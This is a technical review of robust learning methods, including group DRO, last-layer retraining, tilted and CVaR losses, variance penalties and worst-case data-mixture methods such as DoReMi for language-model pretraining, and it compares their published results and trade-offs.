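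Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, group DRO's mean score fell to 65.6%, while ERM scored 73.5% when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy. Labelling a validation set can therefore help more than labelling the whole training set. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class can substitute for those labels when choosing a model. On average over 12 datasets, models chosen this way had worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the best possible choice, compared with 10.2 points below for models chosen by overall accuracy.

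### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed only the final layer of a network:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction.
3. Draw a subset of the validation data in which all groups have equal size, and fit a new last layer to it with a penalty that removes unhelpful features.
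4. Repeat the previous step with ten random subsets and average the results.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The method works because ERM has already learned the necessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

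However, part of the advantage comes from extra data. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, it has about 140 on land, while the training set has 56. Group DRO used the validation images only to choose settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a comparison in which both methods had the same number of minority examples. Group DRO generally gave the stronger correction, though it took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, it raised accuracy on minority examples from almost zero to about 50%, but lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

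A new last layer can't supply features the network never learned. Yang and colleagues rebalanced the last layer and the rest of the network separately. Rebalancing the last layer added 8.1 points of worst-group accuracy on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 on those with rare classes. It added nothing on datasets with rare attributes, where rebalancing the rest of the network added 1.1 points. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

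Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well such retraining works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares several ways of balancing the classes on the same four datasets. Discarding data did consistently worse than the other methods. Among the rest, average accuracy varied only modestly, but worst-group accuracy varied much more.

Some recent comparisons contain no new evidence about group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues report the same group DRO figures as Sagawa and colleagues on the first three datasets. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers. ERM's score on CelebA varied by more than 30 points with tuning, so a new method's lead over a copied figure may partly reflect better tuning.

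Better pretraining can also narrow the gap without any group labels. Yang and colleagues took image networks of the same type, pretrained on different general image collections, and trained them with ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.2% with 1.2 million pretraining images to 69.9% with 14 million and 82.7% with 3.6 billion. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 40.4% to 48.7%, while training a new last layer on the largest of these models gave 72.5%. A network probably learns more about birds than about X-rays from general photographs.

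### Little benefit across patient groups

Worst-group accuracy can rise while other measures get worse. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision on the worse class, the share of predictions of that class that were correct, fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from actual frequencies, rose from 3.3% to 8.0%. Balanced sampling and last-layer retraining had similar side effects. All three methods make the model more likely to predict "blond", which improves accuracy on blond men but also produces more false positives.

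Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, found much less benefit with measures that do not reward such a change. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records in three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and compared ERM on all the data with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their performance on the worst group, and five versions of group DRO.

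With few exceptions, ERM on all the data did best overall and for every group. The exceptions mostly concerned calibration. When predicting deaths in the largest database, balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003. Group DRO reduced it by a similar amount for the oldest patients. But applying group DRO to age groups increased losses for younger patients, worsened their calibration and ranked them less accurately by risk.

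The results probably differ for two reasons. The earlier datasets had a strong shortcut that failed for particular combinations of label and attribute, whereas each patient group included people with and without the outcome. The medical data were also less imbalanced. Black patients, the smallest racial group in the largest database, made up 3.9% of it, while blond men made up 0.9% of CelebA. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case methods may do better with smaller datasets or extreme imbalance. For large medical datasets, they recommend collecting more data on badly served groups, or measurements that better predict their outcomes.

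### One hard group can dominate training

A group may have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict, not because the model fits it poorly. In the largest hospital database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted each group's average rate for every patient in it would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. Group DRO would put more weight on the older patients even if their loss could not be reduced any further.

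In principle, label noise in one group can make group DRO fail badly. Suppose one group's labels are coin flips, so its cross-entropy can't fall below log 2, or 0.69. A model that answers 50% for everybody has a loss of 0.69 in every group, and no model has a lower worst-group loss. The group DRO objective is therefore the same for this useless model as for one that answers 50% only in the noisy group and predicts every other group perfectly.

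During training, the weights drift in the same direction. If the hard group's loss stays at 0.69 and another group's at 0.1, then with a step size of 0.01 the hard group's weight is about 365 times the other's after 1,000 draws from each. The other group's loss can then rise until it approaches 0.69, without the hard group improving. Label noise has a similar effect. If 20% of a group's two-class labels are wrong at random, even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.50 on that group.

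Pfohl and colleagues tried a version of group DRO that subtracts from each group's loss the part due to the group's outcome rate. Of the five versions of group DRO, it harmed the younger patients least, but it did not generally improve on ERM.

### Groups that miss the cause of the errors

Two groups can differ in accuracy and still be the wrong groups to use in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work showed that the model was using chest drains and wires, which were more common in one sex, as signs of disease.

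They built four datasets in which a shortcut agreed with the label for 95% of the examples in one group and 80% in the other, but only 50% in the test data, where it was useless. Reweighting the two groups can't lower the agreement to 50%, because it is still 80% even if all the weight goes to the second group. Reweighting groups defined by both shortcut and label can.

Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with up to 15 ways of defining groups. Some groupings greatly improved on ERM, while others did worse than no correction. They attribute the difference to how closely the training data can match the test data after being reweighted by each grouping. They conclude that the best way to help a particular group is sometimes to train with different groups.

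An inexact group label can still improve worst-group accuracy if it is closely related to the shortcut. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

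Errors in group labels do the most harm to small groups. Suppose that 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds are wrong. About 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land are still labelled correctly, but about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are also labelled as being on land. Half of the recorded group is then easy examples, so its average loss can look acceptable while the model fails on the waterbirds that really are on land.

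### Two-level tilting

Wrong class labels cause the opposite error, because they raise a group's average loss and attract weight that the group may not need. Two-level tilting, from Li and colleagues, addresses this by discounting large losses within each group and then stressing the groups whose remaining loss is high. It first computes a tilted risk R_g with tilt τ inside each group g. It then combines the groups with a second tilt t, where n_g is the size of group g and n is the total number of examples:

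(1/t) log[the sum over groups of (n_g/n) × exp(t × R_g)].

If τ equals t, this reduces to ordinary tilted risk. With negative τ and positive t, an example gets a large weight only if its group has a high tilted risk and the example fits in with the rest of the group.

For example, suppose a rare class has four examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 6, and a common class has fifteen examples with loss 0.1 and one with loss 6. The two examples with loss 6 are mislabeled.

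| Objective | Correct rare examples | Correct common examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| One tilt, t = 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| One tilt, t = −2 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Two tilts, τ = −2 and t = 2 | 65% | 35% | 0% |

A single positive tilt gives almost all the weight to mislabelled examples, and a single negative tilt nearly ignores the rare class. Only combining the two tilts gives most of the weight to correctly labelled examples of the rare class.

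Li and colleagues also used HIV-1 to test methods that emphasize large losses. HIV-1 is the two-class dataset with a 20-to-1 imbalance on which this method beat ERM and GCE under label noise. The table gives accuracy on the rare class, first with clean labels and then with 30% of the labels shuffled.

| Objective | Rare class, clean | Rare class, noisy | Overall, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3% | 24.0% | 83.1% |
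| DRO with variance regularisation | 62.2% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| Focal loss, which stresses hard examples | 80.6% | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| Tilting within and across classes | 83.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% |

The DRO method helped the rare class when the labels were clean, but with noisy labels it did far worse than ERM. After shuffling, about 29% of the examples labeled rare belong to the common class, while only about 1% of those labeled common are wrong. A method that emphasizes large losses to help neglected examples therefore also emphasizes many mislabeled ones. The negative tilt inside each class could reduce the weight of these errors because most of the examples labeled rare were still correct.

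In another test, ten simulated annotators supplied the labels, three of whom answered at random. Tilting the loss by annotator and class, but not by individual example, raised accuracy on the rare class to 80.6%.

The tilt across classes has to be tuned to the data. Li and colleagues used t = 50 when the class imbalance was 20 to 1, but only t = 0.1 on the original data, where the imbalance was 4 to 1. With 30% of the original labels shuffled, the method raised accuracy on the rare class from 65.6% to 85.2%.

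## How much risk sensitivity to use, and what it costs

Every risk-sensitive objective has a setting for its strength: the tilt t, the tail fraction α or the radius of the uncertainty set. Risk sensitivity has three drawbacks that need different remedies, though papers often group them together as a trade-off between robustness and generalisation.

### Three separate costs

One drawback of risk sensitivity is lower average performance, even with unlimited data from the same population. For example, if a model must predict the same number for 90 people with value 0 and 10 people with value 10, ERM gives 1 and CVaR at α = 0.2 gives 5. The average squared error rises from 9 to 25. A developer who wants to serve the smaller group may accept this increase.

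Greater risk sensitivity also increases estimation error, because fewer examples determine the result. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, the objective depends on only about 100 examples at any moment. If the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the sample mean has a standard error of 0.01. CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5.6, and its sample estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about two million examples. Wrong labels also matter more. If 50 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and those examples have the largest losses, they get 0.5% of the weight under ERM and 50% under CVaR.

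The tilt t, the CVaR level α and the chi-squared radius ρ can be compared by the effective number of examples, 1/(w₁² + … + wₙ²), where the wᵢ are the training weights. This is a rough measure of how many examples count. It equals n under ERM and αn under CVaR, and it is at least n/(1 + 2ρ) for a chi-squared ball. For tilted risk it depends on the losses. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation s, it is about n × exp(−t²s²). With s = 1, a tilt of 1 leaves about 3,700 of 10,000 examples. Setting α = 0.37 leaves the same number, and a chi-squared radius of 0.86 leaves at least that many.

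Finally, guarding against a shift raises the loss if that shift never occurs. CVaR can multiply a group's share of the data by up to 1/α. In the example with 90 and 10 people, setting α = 1/3 guards against the smaller group growing to 30% of the population and gives the answer 3. Setting α = 0.2 guards against it growing to 50% and gives the answer 5. The table shows how far each answer's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for the population the model is actually used on.

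| Smaller group's share in use | ERM | CVaR, α = 1/3 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 0 |

If the share rises only to 20%, the model built for 50% does much worse than ERM, even though the shift was in the expected direction. More training data of the same kind would not help. The developer would need to know more about where the model will be used.

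### Penalising variance to improve ordinary generalisation

Risk sensitivity can also lower the average loss on new data from the training distribution. The argument starts from how reliable a sample average is. The usual bound for losses between 0 and 1 allows an error of order 1/√n for every model. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that depends on how much a model's losses vary. For a single model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

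true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2 × sample variance × log(2/δ)/n) + 7 log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

If the losses hardly vary, the square root almost vanishes and the remaining term shrinks like 1/n. Maurer and Pontil therefore suggest choosing the model with the smallest value of

sample mean + k × √(sample variance/n),

where k = 0 gives ERM.

They explain why variability should count against a model even though the sample average of a highly variable loss may be too high just as well as too low. Picking the lowest average out of many favours models whose averages happened to come out too low, and a more variable loss is more likely to have an average far below its true mean.

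Their example compares a model whose loss is always 0.5 with one whose loss is 0 or 1 at random, with a mean slightly above 0.5. The table also covers the reverse case, where the random model's mean is slightly below 0.5. It shows the chance of picking the better model using 100 examples, with ties going to the constant-loss model.

| Mean loss of the variable model | Better model | ERM | Penalty with k = 2.5 |
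|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Constant | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.45 | Variable | 82% | 7% |

When the best model has no variance, the penalised method's excess loss shrinks like 1/n. ERM can't do better than 1/√n, because at every sample size some gap between models of about 1/√n is still hard to detect. The second row shows the penalty's disadvantage when the better model is the more variable one, a situation Maurer and Pontil call "somewhat unnatural".

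They also simulated 500 models, each of which had a loss of a + b or a − b with equal probability. They drew each model's mean a between 0.25 and 0.75 and its spread b between 0 and 0.25, independently of the mean. Over 10,000 such sets of models and sample sizes from 10 to 500, the penalty with k = 2.5 gave consistently lower losses than ERM, but the gain was small compared with the best model's loss of about 0.25.

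### A convex version, and when it helps

The variance penalty is generally not convex, even if the loss is, so a program may not find the best model. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, solve this with a chi-squared ball. The worst-case loss in a small ball of radius ρ is mean + √(2ρ × variance). Setting ρ = c/n turns this into

mean + √(2c × variance/n),

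which is Maurer and Pontil's penalty with k = √(2c), apart from a negligible difference in how they define the sample variance. The worst-case loss is convex whenever the loss is. The formula is exact unless some example's weight would have to become negative, and for losses in a range of width B the error is at most 2Bc/n. With 10,000 examples, c = 5 and B = 1, that is 0.001.

Their guarantee is tighter than a standard one for ERM when the variance of the best model's loss is much smaller than B times its mean. This happens when the best model has a similar, substantial loss on most examples. If some model has almost no loss, ERM already learns at the fast rate and the penalty helps little. Duchi and Namkoong construct a case, which they call "somewhat contrived", where their method's excess loss is of order (log n)/n and ERM's is of order 1/√n.

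The penalty can also do harm. In classical estimation problems where the model's assumed form is correct, ERM is already as accurate as possible in large samples, and the penalty adds a bias of order √(c/n), about as large as the ordinary sampling error. In their classification experiments, the method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones, which is useful but is partly a trade-off between classes rather than an overall improvement.

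Adding the variance penalty to plain error rates doesn't change how classifiers rank, as long as the rates are below 50%. A classifier with error rate p has variance p(1 − p), which rises with p over that range, so the classifier with fewer errors also has the smaller penalty. Hu and colleagues' ranking result for worst-case error leads to the same conclusion. Any benefit must come from the smoother loss used in training.

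This theory is also not useful for large networks. For linear models with d parameters, the guarantee requires c to grow like d log n. When there are more parameters than examples, c/n is no longer small and the bound is uninformative.

Li and colleagues likewise list lower variance among the benefits of positive tilt for generalisation. If that is the aim, the tilt should be weak and should shrink as the dataset grows. A KL ball of radius c/n corresponds to a tilt of about √(2c/(n × variance)), which is 0.06 for 10,000 examples, c = 5 and a variance of 0.25.

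### Shrinking and fixed uncertainty sets

The claim that risk sensitivity helps generalisation is compatible with the claim that it harms it, because the two concern balls of very different sizes. A ball of radius c/n is meant to cover the gap between the sample and the distribution it came from, so it can shrink as more data closes that gap. Collecting more training data does not reduce a shift in who uses the model, so guarding against that shift takes a fixed radius.

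The table shows the difference for a group that makes up 1% of the data. It lists the largest share that the worst-case distribution can assign to that group.

| Training examples | Chi-squared radius 5/n | Chi-squared radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 10.9% |

With 10,000 examples, the shrinking ball keeps the effective number of examples above 9,980, so estimation error hardly rises. However, it gives almost no protection if the group's share doubles after deployment. The fixed ball covers that change but can halve the effective number of examples. A good result for one kind of ball is therefore not evidence that the other works well.

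Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. In their view, this makes DRO a tool against overfitting and leaves large shifts largely unaddressed. Work that allows a fixed radius has mostly measured the worst loss over all distributions in the ball, but a developer would rather know the loss under the one distribution where the model will be used.

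### The best radius depends on the size of the shift

Li, Mao and colleagues bound that loss for Wasserstein balls, which contain the distributions reachable by moving the data a limited average distance. Let D be the distance between the training distribution and the one in use, ρ the radius, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. The excess loss in use is at most the sum of four terms:

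1. L × max(D − ρ, 0), for the part of the shift that lies outside the ball.
2. A penalty for caution, equal to the gap between the worst-case and ordinary loss of the model that is best on the training distribution.
3. The lowest possible loss in training minus the lowest possible loss in use, which no method can change.
4. Estimation error of order 1/√n.

A larger radius reduces the first term until it reaches zero at ρ = D. The penalty for caution keeps growing after that, so a radius larger than the shift only makes the bound worse.

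However, the bound does not prove that DRO beats ERM. For ERM, the first two terms reduce to LD. Under DRO, the penalty for caution can be as large as Lρ, in which case the first two terms sum to L × max(D, ρ), which is never below LD. This happens in the paper's worked example, where a model picks a number x between 0 and 1, its loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. For any radius below 1, DRO picks x = 1, as ERM does. Above 1, it picks x = 0, which has a loss of 1 whatever the data are. The radius therefore can't be tuned to give a moderately cautious answer.

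The paper compares DRO with robust satisficing, in which the developer sets an acceptable training loss instead of a radius, and the method limits how fast the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. In the same example, accepting a loss of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z is 3 in use, the loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ERM. If nothing changes, the loss is 0.6, compared with 0 for ERM. An acceptable loss may be easier to set than a distance between distributions, but it still has to match the shift.

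In one simulation, a shop orders two products before it knows the demand. Leftover stock costs 1 per unit, and a shortage costs 3 per unit for one product and 5 for the other. The researchers set DRO's radius to the true size of the shift but did not specify the shift's direction. As the radius grew, DRO moved stock towards the product with the costlier shortages. This saved a lot when demand for that product rose, but added some cost when demand rose mainly for the other. A developer therefore needs to know the direction of a shift as well as its size.

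A second simulation has ten stores that can order stock early or pay 30 per unit for emergency orders later. Demand rose by a fixed amount, and the researchers set the methods up for smaller and larger rises. When the assumed rise was too small, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM. When it was too large and early stock cost 5 per unit, DRO cost far more than ERM. Its orders were so large that later costs were already close to zero, so any further stock was wasted. At 20 per unit, the same radius led to more moderate orders, and DRO's disadvantage shrank. The same radius can therefore be reasonable in one problem and too large in another, depending on the price of precautions such as early stock.

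These simulations move the data instead of reweighting groups, and they use no neural networks. The earlier CVaR table shows the same pattern in a simple case where group sizes change. In each row, the setting that best matches the shift has the lowest loss.

### Setting the tilt and the tail fraction

With negative tilt, one must choose how strongly to discount large losses. Aminian and colleagues chose t by minimising the part of their error bound that remains with unlimited data, which is made up of the bias from tilting and the contamination term. They tested this choice with logistic regression on 1,000 training examples, to which they added outliers. The table shows the loss on clean data, averaged over three runs, when the outliers were normally distributed. Each cell for tilting gives t and then the loss.

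| Outliers relative to training set | ERM | Best tilt from grid search | Tilt from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | −0.53: 0.00 | −1.40: 0.00 |
| 17.6% | 0.22 | −2.98: 0.15 | −4.91: 0.16 |
| 35.0% | 0.30 | −3.86: 0.16 | −3.33: 0.20 |
| 52.5% | 0.28 | −2.10: 0.11 | −1.93: 0.14 |
| 70.0% | 0.18 | −1.23: 0.14 | −2.28: 0.15 |

The tilt from the bound achieved most of the improvement that grid search found. With Pareto outliers, this tilt gave a loss of 0.01 at every level, but ERM's loss was only 0.01 to 0.03, so there was little room for improvement.

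The chosen tilts do not follow the paper's rule of thumb of using a more negative t as contamination rises. The strongest tilt from the bound came at 17.6% outliers and the weakest at 0.1%, with no steady trend between 17.6% and 70%. Different values of t also gave similar losses. At 70% outliers, the losses for t = −1.23 and t = −2.28 differed by only 0.01.

The larger problem is that the formula requires the total-variation distance between the contaminated and clean distributions, and a moment of the clean losses. Developers whose data contain unknown errors don't know either quantity. If they had enough clean data to estimate both, they could use it for a grid search instead, which did at least as well in all ten tests. The bound is more useful for explaining why an intermediate tilt works best than for finding that tilt.

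Setting α to the share of the smallest group that matters, the obvious rule for positive tilt and CVaR, failed in the CelebA tests by Zhai and colleagues, where the best values of α were more than ten times the share of blond men. The rule would have given α = 0.0085, so each step would have used only three or four images from a minibatch of 400, compared with 100 at α = 0.25. Average accuracy generally rose with α for both CVaR and chi-squared DRO, with or without DORO. Worst-group accuracy under DORO peaked at α = 0.25 and was lower at 0.3. A developer could not have found that peak without measuring accuracy on the groups.

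### Choosing a model without group labels

Researchers usually choose settings by training several models and comparing them on validation data. If those data have no group labels, they can't compare worst-group accuracy and need another score. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues tried choosing by highest average accuracy, lowest CVaR, and lowest CVaR-based DORO loss. The columns below show worst-group accuracies and differ only in which pass through the training data they kept the model from.

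| Training objective | Group labels | Average accuracy | CVaR | DORO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Without group labels, DORO's 18-point lead over ERM disappeared, and ERM was best or tied for best under every score. Training with DORO produced models that worked fairly well for the worst group, but they could not be identified from any of the three scores. The chi-squared methods lost more than 35 points, probably because their accuracy varied so much from one pass to the next.

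CVaR fails as a score for selecting models because it is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so a model with a lower CVaR than another can still have a higher loss on its worst group. Accuracy on the worst fraction of examples is no better, since it ranks models almost exactly as average accuracy does. Zhai and colleagues also mention Minmax and Greedy-Minmax, two selection methods that other researchers proposed in 2021. Neither needs group labels, but both did much worse than selection that uses group labels.

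Zhai and colleagues conclude that no score can be provably better than average accuracy without some assumption about the groups. For example, if the only group that matters is the whole population, the model with the highest average accuracy is the right choice. Their result rules out a method that works for every possible set of groups, but not methods that use partial knowledge of the groups.

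Class labels can supply some of that knowledge. Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class worked well in the 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, but it relies on the neglected group falling mostly in one class, as blond men do. If a model fails a group equally often in every class, worst-class accuracy may reveal little of the problem, and it would be safer to label even a modest validation set by group.

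## Worst-case and tilted losses in language-model training

Language models learn from mixtures of web pages, books, code and other text, so a low average loss can hide a poor fit to some sources. The best-known worst-case method is DoReMi, which uses group DRO to choose how much text to take from each source. Recent evidence for it is mixed. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from The Pile, a public text collection. Average accuracy on 13 tests was 47.9% with DoReMi's proportions and 45.8% with hand-picked ones, but training on web pages alone gave 47.8%.

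Developers usually train language models with the cross-entropy loss on each token. The average loss per token is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. Lower is better for both.

### Why raw worst-case loss selects unpredictable text

Even a perfect model of a source can't predict every word in it. The expected loss on text from a source is

entropy of the source + KL divergence between the source and the model.

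The entropy is the loss that a perfect model would still have, so training can reduce only the divergence. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.1 on news and 3.8 on restaurant reviews, and the entropies are 4.0 and 3.3. Worst-case training on the raw loss would concentrate on news, where the loss can fall by only 0.1, and neglect reviews, where it could fall by 0.5. Group DRO has the same problem in classification when one group has random labels. The problem is common with text because sources naturally differ in entropy.

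Applying CVaR to individual sentences works even worse, because garbled sentences have some of the largest losses. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) tested CVaR without topics on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. The model's perplexity on reviews exceeded 80, while ordinary training reached 43 even when only a tenth of the sentences were reviews.

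### Topic-level CVaR

Oren and colleagues therefore weighted whole topics and subtracted an estimate of each topic's entropy:

1. Sort the training sentences into ten topics with a program that groups them by their vocabulary.
2. For each topic, fit a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, and record its average loss.
3. While training the main model, rank the topics by the main model's loss minus the bigram model's loss.
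4. Put the weight on the highest-ranked topics until they cover a fraction α of the data.

With α = 0.2, a top-ranked topic with 10% of the data gets half the weight, and the next topic gets the other half if it also has at least 10% of the data. A bigram model predicts badly, so its loss overstates the entropy. This does no harm if the overstatement is similar for every topic, because the ranking depends only on differences between topics.

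The main experiment trained Transformers on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and 4.5 million from newswire, and tested them on reviews. The paper does not give the models' number of parameters. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 32 when the training data was reviews alone and 43 when it was the mixture. Topic-level CVaR lowered the 43 by 5.5 points, which is about half of the increase. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model trained on the mixture saw a tenth as many review sentences as one trained on reviews alone, and this may explain part of the increase.

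Both changes to plain CVaR mattered. Without the entropy estimate, training focused almost entirely on news, and perplexity on reviews got worse as their share of the data shrank. The method did worse than ordinary training when there was no shift to guard against. With α = 0.2 and training data made up entirely of reviews, its perplexity was about 2 points higher. Values of α below 0.2 could make the gradients unstable, so Oren and colleagues used 0.2 even when reviews made up only 10% of the data.

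### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced the bigram models with a full language model and used group DRO to choose the training data rather than to train the final model. The method has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a token minus the reference model's loss, or zero if that is negative. Record the average weight of each source over the whole run.
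3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

If L_g is the proxy's average loss on source g and B_g is the reference model's, the second stage minimises the largest value of

q₁(L₁ − B₁) + … + qₘ(Lₘ − Bₘ),

apart from the cut-off at zero. Text that is unpredictable for both models has a small excess loss and attracts little weight. Weighting by the proxy's loss alone, or favouring text that the reference model finds easy, gave lower accuracy.

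On The Pile, which has 22 sources, the method raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of ArXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model used proportions from a 280-million-parameter proxy. The table gives the average log-perplexity over the sources, then the log-perplexity on the worst source.

| Parameters | Default mixture | Proxy trained with group DRO | Ordinary training on new mixture |
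|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.32 / 2.39 | 2.27 / 2.33 | 2.13 / 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.87 / 1.94 | 2.02 / 2.11 | 1.83 / 1.92 |
| 8 billion | 1.64 / 1.71 | Not trained | 1.40 / 1.46 |

The largest model improved on all 22 sources, even those whose share of the training data was reduced. Its accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 points, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The search for proportions took 8% of the compute used to train the large model.

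These gains are better evidence for the new mixture than for worst-case training. At 8 billion parameters, log-perplexity fell by 0.25 on the worst source and 0.24 on average, so the worst source received no special benefit. The billion-parameter proxy, the model trained with group DRO, did worse than the baseline on every source. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by weights works less well than sampling text in the same proportions. Yuan and colleagues later found support for this in their own method, where sampling gave a much lower validation loss than weighting.

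### Later tests of DoReMi

Two other studies compared billion-parameter models by average accuracy on standard tests. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) predicted the best mixture from 512 tiny training runs. *SampleMix* (2025) chooses individual documents by quality and diversity. The table lists their results with those of Yuan and colleagues (2026), and the last column shows the method each study introduced. The studies used different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

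| Year | Training data | Default mixture | DoReMi | Web pages alone | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Pile, 25 billion tokens | 45.1% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| 2025 | SlimPajama, 100 billion tokens | 46.1% | 46.4% | Not tested | 47.8% |
| 2026 | The Pile, 150 billion tokens | 45.8% | 47.9% | 47.8% | 48.5% |

DoReMi beat the default mixture every time. But on The Pile it did no better than training on web pages alone, so most of its gain there may come from using more web text. Liu and colleagues took their DoReMi proportions from the 2023 paper and rescaled them to the 17 sources still available, which may have disadvantaged the method. Average accuracy is also weak evidence of whether DoReMi protects the source with the largest excess loss.

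*DataFlex* (2026) found that at 1.5 billion parameters, DoReMi had the lowest loss on the two largest sources, both made of web pages, but another method did better on smaller sources such as books and scientific papers. At 3 billion parameters, DoReMi lowered log-perplexity from 3.409 to 3.358, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%.

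*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest failures of DoReMi. It compared DoReMi with sampling every source equally, using models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama. DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three combinations and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the others. The largest increase, from 41.6 to 48.5, was on a mixture of web pages, code and Wikipedia. Some increase is to be expected because DoReMi does not aim for the lowest average, but this one is large.

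Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to DoReMi's rule for updating the weights, which in effect assumes that text from one source improves predictions only on that source. But books may help with encyclopedia articles, and code may help very little with either. By measuring these effects during training, their own method beat equal sampling in all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average.

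DoReMi's proportions also depend heavily on the size of the proxy model and how long it trains. In *Chameleon* (2025), the share for ArXiv papers was 25% after 1,000 steps of proxy training and 6% after 10,000. Liu and colleagues point out that the share of web pages in The Pile dropped below 20% when Xie and colleagues used a billion-parameter proxy. A shorter search sometimes works better. In the two combinations where DoReMi did worst for Chen and colleagues, proportions from a much shorter search lowered perplexity from 48.5 to 42.7 and from 41.3 to 37.8.

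Subtracting the reference model's loss can also hide a neglected source. Suppose the lowest possible loss on some source is 2.0, but the reference model has a loss of 3.0 because it saw little of that text. A proxy that also has a loss of 3.0 has no excess loss, so the source gets no extra weight, although its loss could fall by a third. A source whose entropy really is 3.0 would give the same numbers. Xie and colleagues partly address this by repeating the process with the new mixture as the reference. On a second dataset, one round performed only as well as equal sampling, and the second round performed as well as proportions tuned on the test tasks.

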